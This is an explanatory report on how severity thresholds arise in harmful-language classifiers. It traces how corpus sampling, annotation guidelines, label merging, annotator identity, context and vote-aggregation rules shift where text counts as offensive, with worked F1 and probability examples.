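# Severity thresholds in harmful-language classifiers

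## What is a severity threshold, and where does it sit in a classifier?

A harmful-language classifier is a program that estimates whether a piece of text is offensive. Social networks, newspapers and forums run these programs on users' posts because there are far too many for people to read. Chatbot companies also use them, usually calling them guard models, to screen both what people ask and what the chatbot answers.

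The best-known example is Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. At its peak it processed 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). Publishers including the New York Times used it in their comment systems. Jigsaw has announced on its *Perspective API* page that the service will end on 31 December 2026.

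Abusive language ranges in severity from sneers to death threats. For a classifier that has to answer yes or no, the severity threshold is the point in that range where it starts answering yes. In most classifiers, nobody sets this threshold directly. It depends partly on the examples the classifier learned from and partly on a setting that someone chose afterwards, and the two are easy to confuse.

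### One comment through the pipeline

Suppose someone writes "You're an idiot" on a Wikipedia discussion page, and researchers are building a corpus (a collection of labelled texts) from such pages. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020) used a real corpus of this kind, with about 160,000 comments, in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*.

The first step is choosing which comments to collect. Random sampling finds very little abuse (Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko cite an estimate of 0.1% to 3% of tweets), so the Wikipedia corpus also includes comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for breaking its rules. This selection can make the abuse in a corpus milder or more severe than on the site as a whole.

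Ten crowd workers then judge whether each comment is rude, hateful, aggressive, disrespectful or unreasonable in a way likely to make someone leave the conversation, and the majority decides the label. If seven of them think so, the comment is labelled toxic, and the final label does not record that three disagreed. The finished corpus has 15,362 toxic comments and 144,324 normal ones, so its class share, the proportion with the offensive label, is just under 10%.

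Next comes training. A typical model, such as the one that Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, fine-tuned, turns a text into two raw numbers, $z_1$ for "offensive" and $z_0$ for "not offensive". A standard formula converts them into a probability:

$$p = \frac{e^{z_1}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_0}}$$

If $z_1 = 1.5$ and $z_0 = 0.5$, then $p$ is about 0.73. Training adjusts the model's weights so that $p$ moves towards 1 for texts labelled offensive and towards 0 for the rest. Training doesn't use severity, so if the annotators gave "You're an idiot" and a death threat the same label, it moves $p$ towards the same value for both.

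The probability $p$ is the score, and whoever deploys the classifier decides what to do with it. On forums that run the software Discourse, for example, an administrator can set a toxicity score above which Discourse asks users whether they really want to post their comment. A comment that scores 0.73 prompts the question if the setting is 0.7, but not if it is 0.8. Other sites delete high-scoring comments, hide them or send them to a human moderator.

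Hartmann and colleagues warn that Perspective's score, a number between 0 and 1, does not correspond to how severe the text is, how common the abuse is, or how many annotators would agree. Google's *Safety settings*, a guide for developers who use its Gemini models, illustrates the difference between probability and severity with two sentences. "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", although a reader might well find the second more severe.

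### A scale from harmless to threatening

Locating a severity threshold requires a scale of severity. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, proposed a continuous scale for hate speech with named levels. Neutral speech is at 0, bias at 1, hostility (which includes insults) at 2, dehumanization at 3, threats or support of violence at 4, and calls for genocide at 5. Counterspeech and supportive speech get negative numbers.

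Their scale covers speech about protected groups, but the same idea works for abuse in general. In the version used here, 0 is the centre of harmless posts, which scatter a little around it, 2 is an ordinary insult, and 4 is an open threat. These numbers are a convention, and the distances between them do not mean much. Here are five invented comments, with the labels that two groups of annotators might give them. The label cut-point is the lowest severity that a group marks as offensive.

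| Severity | Comment | Strict labelling (cut-point 1) | Lenient labelling (cut-point 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "The library closes early on Fridays." | not offensive | not offensive |
| 1 | "Did you even read the article, or do you just like typing?" | offensive | not offensive |
| 2 | "You're an idiot." | offensive | not offensive |
| 3 | "You're vermin, and this town would be better off without you." | offensive | offensive |
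| 4 | "I know your street. Tonight I'm going to break your legs." | offensive | offensive |

Both groups may agree perfectly that the comments get worse from top to bottom. They still disagree about two labels out of five.

Severity is separate from the type of abuse (a threat can be racist, sexist or merely personal) and from how openly someone words it. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko distinguish explicit abuse, which contains obscene or offensive expressions such as "stupid" or "scum", from implicit abuse such as stereotyping. Neither kind has a fixed place on the scale. "It would be a pity if something happened to your shop" contains no rude words but belongs close to 4. Conversely, Discourse's documentation describes an affectionate post containing a swear word, which the standard toxicity model flags at its default threshold.

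### Cut-point, boundary and threshold

The people who make the corpus set the label cut-point. It may come from written guidelines, from the annotators' own sense of what is rude, or from a researcher long after the annotation is finished. Civil Comments, a widely used collection of reader comments from about 50 news sites, has continuous toxicity scores. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an analysis of how classifiers reach their verdicts, turned these scores into labels by counting everything at 0.5 or above as toxic. With a different cut-point, the same human judgements would have produced a different set of comments labelled toxic.

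A trained model's decision boundary is the severity at which it switches from passing texts to flagging them, under the usual rule that a probability of at least 0.5 means "offensive". Nobody chooses this severity directly, and it may not match the label cut-point. The boundary is also blurry, because two insults of equal severity can get quite different scores if one contains a familiar swear word.

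The deployer sets the operating threshold on the classifier's scale of scores. Moving it changes how severe a post must be to get flagged, without any retraining. Studies use quite different thresholds. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), a large experiment on online behaviour, used a Perspective score of 0.2 as its threshold for counting a post as toxic. An earlier study by Avalle and colleagues used 0.6 with the same tool, and *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) adopted that figure for two models from another family, Detoxify. A post that Perspective scores at 0.4 would count as toxic with the 0.2 threshold but not with the 0.6 threshold.

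*"You" Is Not Toxic* also tried another way of setting the threshold. For each of seven classifiers, it found the threshold at which the classifier flags the same share of comments as the human labels do. If people marked 10% of the comments, the classifier flags its top-scoring 10%, though these may not be the same comments.

Some commercial filters let the customer set a threshold on the probability of harm, and others on its severity. Google's Gemini settings block by probability (high, medium, low or negligible). Google's *Safety and content filters*, which documents its cloud service, lists separate scores for probability and severity in each category. Microsoft grades text as safe, low, medium or high in severity, and its documentation gives "I hate you! You are so stupid." as an example of low-severity hate. Microsoft filters only medium and high by default, so this insult would pass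 unless the customer changed the setting, assuming the system grades it as the documentation does.

### Counting the mistakes

To find out where a classifier draws its line, researchers run it on texts with known labels and count. Take 200 comments, half of them offensive:

| | Classifier flags | Classifier passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 offensive comments | 60 | 40 |
| 100 harmless comments | 10 | 90 |

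If the labels reflect the platform's policy, the 10 harmless comments that the classifier flags are false positives (over-blocking), and the 40 offensive comments that it passes are false negatives (under-blocking).

Precision is the share of flagged comments that are offensive, here 60 out of 70, or 0.857. Recall is the share of offensive comments that the classifier flags, here 60 out of 100, or 0.60. A cautious classifier can have high precision and low recall. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reports precision in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) as the percentage of removals that were correct. It estimates this figure by reviewing samples of content it has acted on. These samples leave out the abuse that Meta's systems missed, so they cannot be used to measure recall.

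F1 combines the two into one number, their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

In the example, the F1 score for the harmful class is 0.706. For the harmless class, precision is 90 out of 130 and recall is 90 out of 100, which gives an F1 score of 0.783. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores, 0.744. Ren and colleagues prefer macro-F1 to accuracy because their test sets are unbalanced. In one of them, 88.2% of the texts are offensive, so a program that flagged every text would be 88.2% accurate.

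The score of a program that flags every text is a useful comparison for classifiers, and this report calls it the flag-everything baseline. The program's recall is always 1 and its precision equals the class share $s$, so its F1 is $2s/(1+s)$. When half the texts are offensive, its F1 is 0.667, which looks respectable even though the program doesn't distinguish offensive texts from harmless ones. The baseline is 0.18 at a class share of 10% and 0.94 at 88.2%. Macro-F1 is harder to inflate this way because the program scores 0 on the harmless class. On the balanced set, its macro-F1 is only 0.333.

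Moving the severity threshold also changes the baseline F1, the score a classifier would get by flagging everything. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set for chatbot filters in which half the items are benign and the rest are split equally into four tiers, from low to extreme. Under its strict rule, everything above benign counts as unsafe, and flagging every item gives an F1 of 0.667. Under its loose rule, only the top two tiers, a quarter of the items, count as unsafe, and flagging every item gives 0.40. A fall in a classifier's F1 from the strict rule to the loose one may therefore be partly due to the smaller share of unsafe items.

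Two classifiers can have similar F1 scores but make different kinds of mistakes. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko trained one model on equal numbers of toxic and normal Wikipedia comments and another on the full corpus, which had roughly one toxic comment for every ten normal ones. When they tested both on tweets, the macro-F1 scores were 0.896 and 0.899, but the first model caught more of the abuse and wrongly flagged more of the ordinary tweets. Choosing an operating threshold involves the same trade-off between catching abuse and avoiding false alarms. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* chose a threshold of 0.2 because F1 was higher there than at 0.1, even though 0.1 caught more of the toxic posts.

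All of these numbers depend on the cut-point used to label the test set. Leaving "You're an idiot" unflagged counts as a miss on a strictly labelled test set but as correct on a leniently labelled one, so a classifier can score very well on a lenient test even if it lets every ordinary insult through.

### Harsh, strict, lenient, severe

A harsher benchmark is a corpus whose offensive class contains more severe language than another's. This can happen because the annotators were lenient and marked only the worst texts, because the collectors looked for threats, or both. The term can be confusing because "harsh" describes the texts, while a classifier trained on them should be more permissive, since it has learned to associate "offensive" with severe language.

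In measurement theory, "severe" has its own meaning when it describes a person. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) uses a statistical model in which more severe raters are less likely to label comments as hateful, because they demand more before agreeing that hatefulness is present.

Thresholds cause similar confusion because a lower threshold means stricter enforcement, as Ding and colleagues note for their filter. On its page about severity levels, Microsoft uses "most restrictive" for the setting that flags only the most severe content and therefore blocks the least. On another page, it uses "strictest" in the usual sense, for filtering low, medium and high severity content together.

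The claim is that training a classifier on harsher examples leaves milder abuse unflagged. If we trained one classifier on the strict labels in the table of five comments and another on the lenient labels, with many more texts of each kind and the same operating threshold, the second should not flag the sneer and the insult that the first one flags.

A classifier trained on lenient labels treats insults as harmless because the labels do. Selective collection is a more interesting case, where the corpus contains threats and harmless posts but hardly any insults, so the labels don't establish which side of the threshold an insult should fall on. Real corpora also differ in topic, class share and how openly abuse is worded, and any of these differences could make a classifier miss an insult for reasons unrelated to severity.

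## How differently do annotated corpora define offensive language?

Researchers often train or test harmful-language classifiers on the same few corpora. All of them can supply a yes-or-no label for "offensive", but they differ in the instructions annotators followed and in how researchers found the texts. Six of the most used corpora appear below, along with one from 2026 that grades its texts by severity.

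### Where the texts come from

Abuse is rare in random posts, so most collectors search for it. For *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) started with Hatebase, a list of words and phrases that internet users identified as hate speech. They found 33,458 Twitter users who had written these terms, downloaded those users' timelines (85.4 million tweets) and drew about 25,000 tweets that contained a listed term.

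Waseem and Hovy searched Twitter in 2016 for slurs and other terms about religious, sexual, gender and ethnic minorities. Their corpus consists of labels and tweet identifiers, so other researchers have to download the texts, which may no longer be available. When Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck (2019) downloaded them for *Studying Generalisability Across Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, only 17 of the 1,972 racist tweets were left, so their copy was in effect a corpus of sexism.

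Ousidhoum, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Multilingual and Multi-Aspect Hate Speech Analysis*, also began by searching for slurs and demeaning phrases to build MLMA, a corpus of tweets in English, French and Arabic. They noticed that arguments about controversial topics such as feminism attracted insults, so they searched for those topics too. Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media*, used blander search terms, such as "she is" and "gun control", for OLID, the Offensive Language Identification Dataset. They wanted about 30% of the tweets to be offensive, and dropped some phrases that turned up too little abuse in a trial.

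The other common design, used in the Wikipedia toxicity corpus described earlier, adds some extra abuse to a random sample. That corpus extends a collection that Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) built for *Ex Machina*. The extra comments in that collection came from users Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, and were written around the time of the block. *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior* (Founta, Djouvas and colleagues, 2018) combines random tweets from Twitter's public stream with "boosted" ones, which had a strongly negative tone and at least one word from a dictionary of offensive terms.

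In *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)*, Kaur, Kaur and colleagues (2026) cut 397 Punjabi songs from YouTube into segments of about 30 seconds. They picked some songs that might contain violence, drugs or gangs, and some relatively harmless mainstream ones.

| Corpus | What annotators looked for | How the texts were found | Labels | Size | Offensive share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Racism or sexism, by a list of 11 criteria | Search for slurs and minority-related terms | racism, sexism, none | 16,914 tweets | 31.7% |
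| Davidson and colleagues | Hatred of a group, or intent to humiliate or insult its members; other offensive language separately | Hatebase terms | hate speech, offensive, neither | 24,783 tweets | 83.2% |
| Wikipedia toxicity | Rude, hateful, aggressive, disrespectful or unreasonable comments likely to make someone leave | Random comments, plus comments by blocked users | toxic, normal | 159,686 comments | 9.6% |
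| Founta and colleagues | Strongly impolite, rude or hurtful language using profanity; hatred of a group separately | Random tweets, plus negative tweets with offensive words | abusive, hateful, normal, spam | 99,996 tweets | 32.1% |
| OLID | Any profanity, or a targeted offence, veiled or direct | Keywords, half of the tweets from political ones | offensive, not offensive | 14,100 tweets | 32.9% |
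| MLMA (English part) | Dangerous, hateful, offensive, disrespectful or fearful language | Slurs, then controversial topics | abusive, hateful, offensive, disrespectful, fearful, normal (combinations allowed) | 5,647 tweets | 88.3% |
| Punjabi songs | Harmful, abusive, degrading or threatening content, including the glorification of drugs and gangs | Songs chosen for varied themes | non-toxic, or toxic with a severity of mild, moderate or severe | 2,396 segments | 29.4% |

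The last column counts a text as offensive if it has any label other than "none", "neither", "normal", "spam" or their equivalents. Davidson's corpus has 1,430 tweets labelled as hate speech and 19,190 labelled offensive, which together make up 20,620 of its 24,783 tweets, or 83.20%. Swamy and colleagues report 77.43% for the same corpus. They list both labels as positive, but their percentage matches the 19,190 "offensive" tweets alone.

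### Five comments under three definitions

The definitions look similar in a table, and it is easier to see how they differ by applying them. Here are the five invented comments again, with the labels they would probably get from annotators who followed the instructions closely. (Real annotators often don't, which is a separate source of disagreement.)

| Comment | Wikipedia toxicity | OLID | Waseem and Hovy |
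|---|---|---|---|
| "The library closes early on Fridays." | normal | not offensive | none |
| "Did you even read the article, or do you just like typing?" | toxic, if it seems likely to drive someone away | offensive, if read as a veiled insult | none |
| "You're an idiot." | toxic | offensive | none |
| "You're vermin, and this town would be better off without you." | toxic | offensive | none, unless it attacks someone as a member of a minority |
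| "I know your street. Tonight I'm going to break your legs." | toxic | offensive | none |

The last column is strange as a severity threshold because a threat of violence gets the same label, "none", as a notice about library hours. Waseem and Hovy were looking for racism and sexism, and this threat is neither. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko left the "none" tweets out of their test set because the class mixes harmless tweets with abuse that is not racist or sexist. Treating "none" as "not offensive" therefore counts some possibly severe abuse as harmless.

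Although the same criteria have no cut-point for personal abuse, they set a low one for prejudice. They cover negative stereotypes of a minority, criticism of a minority without a well-founded argument, and support for hashtags such as #BanIslam. A polite remark that women will never understand football would count as sexist, even though it would rank near the bottom of most severity scales.

OLID and the Wikipedia corpus treat the five comments almost identically, but they differ over swearing. One of OLID's example tweets celebrates the end of the worst experience of the writer's life, with one swear word for emphasis. It is labelled "offensive" because any profanity is enough under OLID's guidelines, yet it would be very unlikely to make anyone leave a Wikipedia discussion. About 12% of OLID's offensive tweets (551) have no target, a category that Zampieri and colleagues describe as general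 profanity and swearing.

### One word for several classes

The label names make the corpora even harder to compare, because the same word can mean different things. MLMA annotators were told to use "abusive" for tweets that sound dangerous. In Founta's corpus, "abusive" means rude language with profanity, which includes ordinary sweary insults that the MLMA instructions would class as "offensive" or "disrespectful". "Offensive" is the umbrella term in OLID and includes hate speech, but in Davidson's corpus it means offensive language that falls short of hate speech.

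Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020), in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, tried to measure how much such classes differ. They used six corpora, including Davidson's, Waseem and Hovy's and the Wikipedia toxicity data, and represented each message by word vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar contexts. They then averaged the vectors for each label and computed the distances between the averages.

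Some labels with similar names were close together. Davidson's hate speech was near the Wikipedia label "identity hate", but it was further from Waseem and Hovy's hate speech. Two labels meant as umbrella terms, "toxicity" in the Wikipedia data and "aggression" in a corpus of Facebook posts, were not close. The most important result for severity is that "toxic" was very far from "severe toxic" within the Wikipedia data. Fortuna and colleagues had not expected this, since the names suggest that the two differ mainly in intensity. They concluded that researchers use so many definitions for equivalent concepts that most public datasets are incompatible.

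I would be careful about how much of this is due to the definitions.

Averaged word vectors mostly reflect vocabulary and topic. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko point out that Waseem and Hovy's corpus has many tweets about women in sports. That alone would separate it from other hate speech collections, even if all the annotators had applied the same standard. The distances between these vectors are a good reason not to pool the classes blindly, but they don't show where annotators set the severity threshold for each label.

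Fortuna and colleagues also found inconsistent labels in the Wikipedia data. Insults and threats are supposed to be subtypes of toxicity, but 301 comments labelled as insults and 22 labelled as threats lack the "toxic" label.

A second experiment ran Perspective API on the six corpora. Perspective's F1 was higher on Davidson's merged offensive class than on the Wikipedia comments, even though its training data included Wikipedia comments. The gap may reflect the larger share of offensive items in Davidson's corpus rather than labels that suit Perspective better, since flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.91 on that corpus and only 0.18 on the Wikipedia data.

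### Why class share does not reveal the cut-point

It is tempting to read the last column of the corpus table as a measure of strictness. Davidson's annotators marked 83.2% of their tweets and the Wikipedia annotators 9.6% of their comments, so Davidson's annotators must have been much easier to offend. But the share depends on what people read as well as on how they judged it. If $q(v)$ is the proportion of collected texts at severity $v$, and $c$ is the label cut-point, then the class share is

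$$s = \sum_{v \ge c} q(v)$$

We cannot determine both $c$ and $q$ from $s$ alone. Suppose that 1,000 random posts include 15 at severity 1, 10 at severity 2, 4 at severity 3 and 1 at severity 4, with the rest harmless. Strict annotators with a cut-point of 1 would mark 30 of them, or 3%. Now suppose that a search for slurs returns 1,000 posts, including 200 at severity 3 and 100 at severity 4. Lenient annotators with a cut-point of 3 would mark 30% of these, ten times the strict annotators' share.

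In real corpora, the share of text labeled offensive varies with how the text was sampled, even when the annotation instructions stay the same. Wulczyn and colleagues asked crowd workers whether a comment contained a personal attack or harassment. The majority said yes for 0.9% of 37,611 random comments and 16.9% of 78,126 comments from around the time of a block. In OLID, the offensive share was 0% for tweets found by searching for "medical marijuana" (a term the team tried and dropped), 21.0% for "you are", and 58.9% for tweets that Twitter had flagged as unsafe. Founta's boosted tweets also had a much higher share of abusive and hateful language than the random ones.

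Even the treatment of spam changes the share of tweets counted as offensive in Founta's corpus. Swamy and colleagues count the 14,030 spam tweets as not offensive, which gives a share of 32.1%. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko leave spam out, which raises the share to 37.4% although the labels on the remaining tweets are the same.

Davidson and colleagues collected tweets using the Hatebase lexicon, and the majority of coders labelled only 5% of them as hate speech. The share in an earlier Twitter study was 11.6%, and Davidson and colleagues suggest that their stricter criteria for hate speech are the likely reason for the difference. They may be right, but the comparison only works if the two collections contained equally hateful tweets, and Hatebase is imprecise. Its entries include "bird" and "charlie", which people rarely use hatefully.

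Isolating the effect of a definition requires labelling the same texts under different instructions. *I Feel Offended, Don't Be Abusive!* (Caselli, Basile and colleagues, 2020) comes close to this by relabelling OLID for abusive language, defined as hurtful language that a speaker uses to insult or offend another person or group. Of the 4,640 tweets that OLID labels offensive, 1,713 were not abusive under the new definition, including one that tells a friend "I miss you", followed by a swear word. The share of tweets labelled positive fell from 32.9% to 20.8%.

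This is the best evidence here that instructions alone can move a label boundary, though it did not move purely along the severity scale. The new definition requires a target, excludes most quoted abuse and treats a tweet as not abusive if its meaning is unclear without context. The annotators also changed, from crowd workers for OLID to the researchers themselves for the new labels. The target requirement cannot explain most of the change, because 1,321 of the 1,651 tweets in the training portion that lost their offensive status had been labelled as targeted in OLID.

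### Merging labels moves the line

Most experiments need a yes-or-no label, so researchers merge the classes they are given into two. This means choosing a cut-point, even if they don't think of it that way.

In Davidson's corpus, 5.8% of tweets count as offensive if the class includes only hate speech, and 83.2% if it also includes offensive language. A tweet that quotes a sexist rap lyric can be harmless under the first definition and offensive under the second, even though the annotators' judgements are the same. Merging the categories also changes the typical offensive example. Annotators had decided that 93% of the merged class was *not* hate speech, so its training examples contain far more casual swearing than hatred.

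Merging the "hate speech" and "offensive language" labels only approximates a lower severity threshold, because the labels differ in type as well as severity. Davidson and colleagues found that their coders tended to treat racist and homophobic terms as hateful but sexist ones as merely offensive. Keeping only the hate speech therefore removes some sexist abuse that might be quite severe, along with the milder language we meant to exclude.

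The choice is less obvious for MLMA. Five people judged each tweet, and if two agreed on one label and two on another, the tweet got both. Of the 1,359 English tweets labeled "normal", 698 also have at least one hostile label. Ren and colleagues count a tweet as not offensive only if "normal" is its sole label, so all 698 count as offensive. If every tweet labeled "normal" counted as not offensive, the offensive share of the English tweets would be 75.9% instead of 88.3%. The annotators disagreed about these 698 tweets, so the rule determines how borderline cases are classified.

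In the examples so far, another researcher can merge the original labels differently, but Founta and colleagues merged theirs before the main annotation began. They started with seven labels, including separate ones for offensive, abusive and aggressive language, and tested them on 300 tweets. They then sent the 88 tweets that people had judged inappropriate to a larger group, usually about 20 workers per tweet. The workers mostly disagreed about which label fitted, and often used "offensive" and "abusive" for the same tweets.

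The team combined offensive, abusive and aggressive language under the label "abusive". It also dropped "cyberbullying", a label that workers rarely chose and whose definition mentioned threats and coercion. Agreement improved greatly, with at least four out of five annotators choosing the same label for almost 70% of the test tweets, though the team acknowledges that it had made the task simpler. The finished corpus does not distinguish levels of severity within the abusive class, so a crude insult and a threat to break someone's legs can have the same label. Separating them would require reading the tweets again.

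The Punjabi song corpus keeps the grades. A single profanity or a brief mention of harmful behaviour is mild, sustained glorification or a general threat is moderate, and explicit violence, a named target or incitement is severe. Of the 705 toxic segments, 112 are mild, 357 moderate and 236 severe, so a researcher can choose where to draw the line:

| Lowest severity counted as offensive | Segments | Class share |
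|---|---|---|
| Mild | 705 | 29.4% |
| Moderate | 593 | 24.7% |
| Severe | 236 | 9.8% |

The texts and judgements stay fixed here, and only the cut-point changes. However, the scale measures harmful content in songs, not just abuse of a person. A verse that celebrates drug use is toxic under these guidelines even if it insults nobody, and about 70% of the toxic segments have a positive sentiment label. The bottom of the scale also depends partly on how ties were broken. Kaur and colleagues counted a segment as toxic when four annotators judged it and split evenly.

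## Why do annotators draw the line in different places, and how is this measured?

The Punjabi song corpus needs a tie-breaking rule because annotators given the same text and instructions still disagree. Loose instructions are part of the reason. In Hou (2024), *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity*, two people labelled 400 tweets from Davidson's corpus and were asked only whether each tweet was toxic or offensive. They agreed on 76.5%. Two other people used detailed criteria and agreed on 92.5% of the same tweets. Under those criteria, a tweet is toxic only if it explicitly targets someone else and is at least mildly aggressive. Annotators score aggression by adding one point for a slur or vulgar word and half a point for a rhetorical question.

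The criteria may deserve less credit than these figures suggest, because both annotators who used them were linguistics students trained in the task, while one of the other two studied marketing. Consistent labels can also differ from the labels someone else wants. Annotators with the criteria agreed with annotators without them on only 66% to 76% of the tweets, so the criteria seem to have changed which tweets counted as toxic, not just how reliably people spotted them.

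### Who is judging

*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) tested whether annotators' identities affect their labels, using 25,500 reader comments from Civil Comments. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and a third mentioned neither. Each comment got five ratings from each of three pools of American raters: people who identified as African American, people who identified as LGBTQ, and a control pool who identified as neither. This produced 382,500 ratings in total.

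The table compares the control pool with the other two. Odds are the probability of applying a label divided by the probability of not applying it, so an odds ratio below 1 means the control pool was less likely to apply the label.

| Label | Odds ratio, control to African American pool | Odds ratio, control to LGBTQ pool |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.986 (not significant) | 0.957 |
| Identity attack | 0.942 | 0.905 |
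| Insult | 1.066 | 0.930 |
| Profanity | 0.954 | 0.957 |
| Threat | 0.714 | 0.820 |

Most of these differences are tiny. If the LGBTQ pool rated 10% of comments toxic, a ratio of 0.957 would put the control pool at about 9.6%. The largest gap is for threats, where the control pool would flag about 0.7% of comments if the African American pool flagged 1%. Control raters were less likely than African American raters to label a comment a threat but slightly more likely to label one an insult, so neither pool had a lower threshold for both labels.

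The averages hide a lot of disagreement about individual comments. On about 12% of comments, the control pool's mean toxicity rating differed from the African American pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale, and the figure for the LGBTQ pool was almost the same. These gaps went in both directions and largely cancelled out. Of the comments with these gaps, 71% mentioned an identity group, compared with about half of the comments on which the pools' averages matched exactly. Annotators' own identity therefore probably matters more when a comment mentions an identity group. But it cannot account for all of the 12%, because two random groups of five people would also differ by a full point on some comments.

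Recruitment may have made the three pools more alike. Candidates had to get at least 75% of the screening questions right, and they saw an explanation whenever they got one wrong, so all three pools had learned much the same standard before they started rating. The raters were also all between 18 and 35.

*Who and What?* (2026) examines what explains the variation in offensiveness ratings in another corpus, POPQUORN. Seven effects remained after the analysis, and five of them were features of the text, such as negative sentiment, hateful or vulgar words, and names of national, religious or political groups. No annotator characteristic remained on its own. Age mattered only in combination with wording, as hateful words had a greater effect on the ratings of older annotators. This suggests that knowing the demographics of a corpus's annotators would not help much in guessing its cut-point.

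### What annotators can see

"Great argument!" is usually a compliment, but it may be sarcastic in reply to a post that calls someone inherently stupid. Annotators usually see only the comment. In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) gave 250 comments from Wikipedia discussions to two separate groups of crowd workers. One group saw only the comment, and the other also saw the previous comment and the discussion's title. Three workers from each group judged each comment, and the majority decided its label. The group without context labelled 11 comments toxic (4.4%), and the group with context labelled 16 toxic (6.4%). Nine comments were labelled toxic only with context, and four only without it.

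Thirteen changed labels are weak evidence. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as nine to four would occur about 27% of the time. A larger collection gives stronger evidence, with workers labelling 0.6% of 10,000 random comments toxic without context and 1.5% of another 10,000 with it. However, Pavlopoulos and colleagues had found that workers tended to ignore long threads, so the researchers also asked them whether the previous comment was more or less toxic. That question may have made workers more alert to toxicity.

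A year later, some of the same researchers got the opposite result. In *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021) took 10,000 Civil Comments posts that had already been judged without context. They asked new raters to judge them with the previous post visible. With context, the share of raters who found a post toxic fell for 24.3% of the posts, rose for 9.6% and stayed the same for the rest. Their paper describes this as consistent with the 2020 study, although context had increased the number of toxic labels in that study.

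Part of the fall is probably an artefact of the number of raters. The original round had ten raters per post and the new one had five, and a larger group is more likely to include at least one person who objects. If each rater has a 5% chance of flagging a post, with or without context, its score would be lower in the five-rater round 31% of the time and higher 21% of the time. For posts that almost nobody flags, the ratio of falls to rises approaches two to one. Xenos and colleagues observed about two and a half to one, so the number of raters could explain much of the imbalance, but not all.

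The rest may be due to the different websites, because an earlier post can make a comment look better or worse. "Keep the hell out" sounds hostile until we learn that someone had just asked for the title of a film. The yes-or-no label still changed at about the same rate in both studies, for 5.2% of comments in 2020 and 5.3% in 2021. Some of these changes would have happened anyway because different people were judging.

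The layout of the annotation form also affects the labels. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) collected labels for about 3,000 tweets from Davidson's corpus using five versions of the form, with three annotations per tweet in each version. One version put all the options on a single screen, while others split them across two screens or asked about offensive language before hate speech. The researchers then trained separate models on the labels from each version and found that performance depended on which version the labels came from.

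### When abuse is rare in the batch

Annotators read comments in batches, and the other comments in a batch may affect how they judge a mild insult. The best-known experiments on this kind of effect used coloured dots. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%, and these students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

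The effect persisted when the researchers warned students that blue dots would become rarer, and when they offered $10 to the most consistent participants. It reversed when blue dots became more common. Levari and colleagues found the same widening with faces that looked more or less threatening and with research proposals that were more or less ethical.

If annotators of offensive language behave like this, they should label strictly when a batch contains very little abuse and leniently when it is full of slurs. In *Ruddit*, Hada, Sudhir and colleagues (2021) similarly worry that people who have just read several highly offensive comments may no longer find a moderately offensive one offensive. A corpus built by searching for slurs would then be a harsher benchmark, both because it would contain more severe language and because its annotators would let more of the mild abuse pass.

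There seems to be no direct test of this with offensive language, though, and other research gives some reason for doubt. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that in most studies of visual search, people become more conservative when targets are rare and miss more of them. Feedback may explain the difference. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesion images, rarity made volunteers more conservative if they learned after each image whether they had been right. Without feedback, this effect disappeared, and a slight shift the other way was not statistically significant.

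Crowd workers who label comments mostly don't find out whether each answer was right, so their concept of abuse seems more likely to widen. This would be easy to check by putting the same mild insults into one batch with 5% severe abuse and another with 50%.

### How votes become a label

Once the annotators have disagreed, someone has to decide what the label will be. Suppose that 30% of a large pool of annotators would flag a certain comment, and that three people from the pool judge it. The probability that at least two of them flag it is

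$$3 \times 0.3^2 \times 0.7 + 0.3^3 = 0.216$$

A majority vote therefore labels the comment offensive 22% of the time. If a single objection is enough, the probability is $1 - 0.7^3 = 0.657$, or 66%. If all three must object, it is less than 3%. The table shows the same calculation for other comments.

| Share of the pool that would flag the comment | Any one of three | At least two of three | All three |
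|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 66% | 22% | 3% |
| 50% | 88% | 50% | 13% |
| 70% | 97% | 78% | 34% |

The rule for combining annotators' judgments matters more when there are more annotators. Suppose 30% of people would find a comment offensive. If ten people judge it, as in the Wikipedia toxicity corpus, at least six would find it offensive about 5% of the time, while at least one would 97% of the time. The treatment of ties also matters. If four people judge the comment, it counts as offensive 35% of the time when a tie is enough, as in the Punjabi song corpus, but only 8% of the time when a majority is required.

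A majority vote also doesn't show why annotators disagree. A comment might be mildly rude, so that each annotator has a 30% chance of objecting to it. Or it might deeply offend 30% of annotators and nobody else, perhaps because it uses a slur that the others don't recognise. In either case, a majority of three random annotators would label it offensive 22% of the time.

### Separating the rater from the comment

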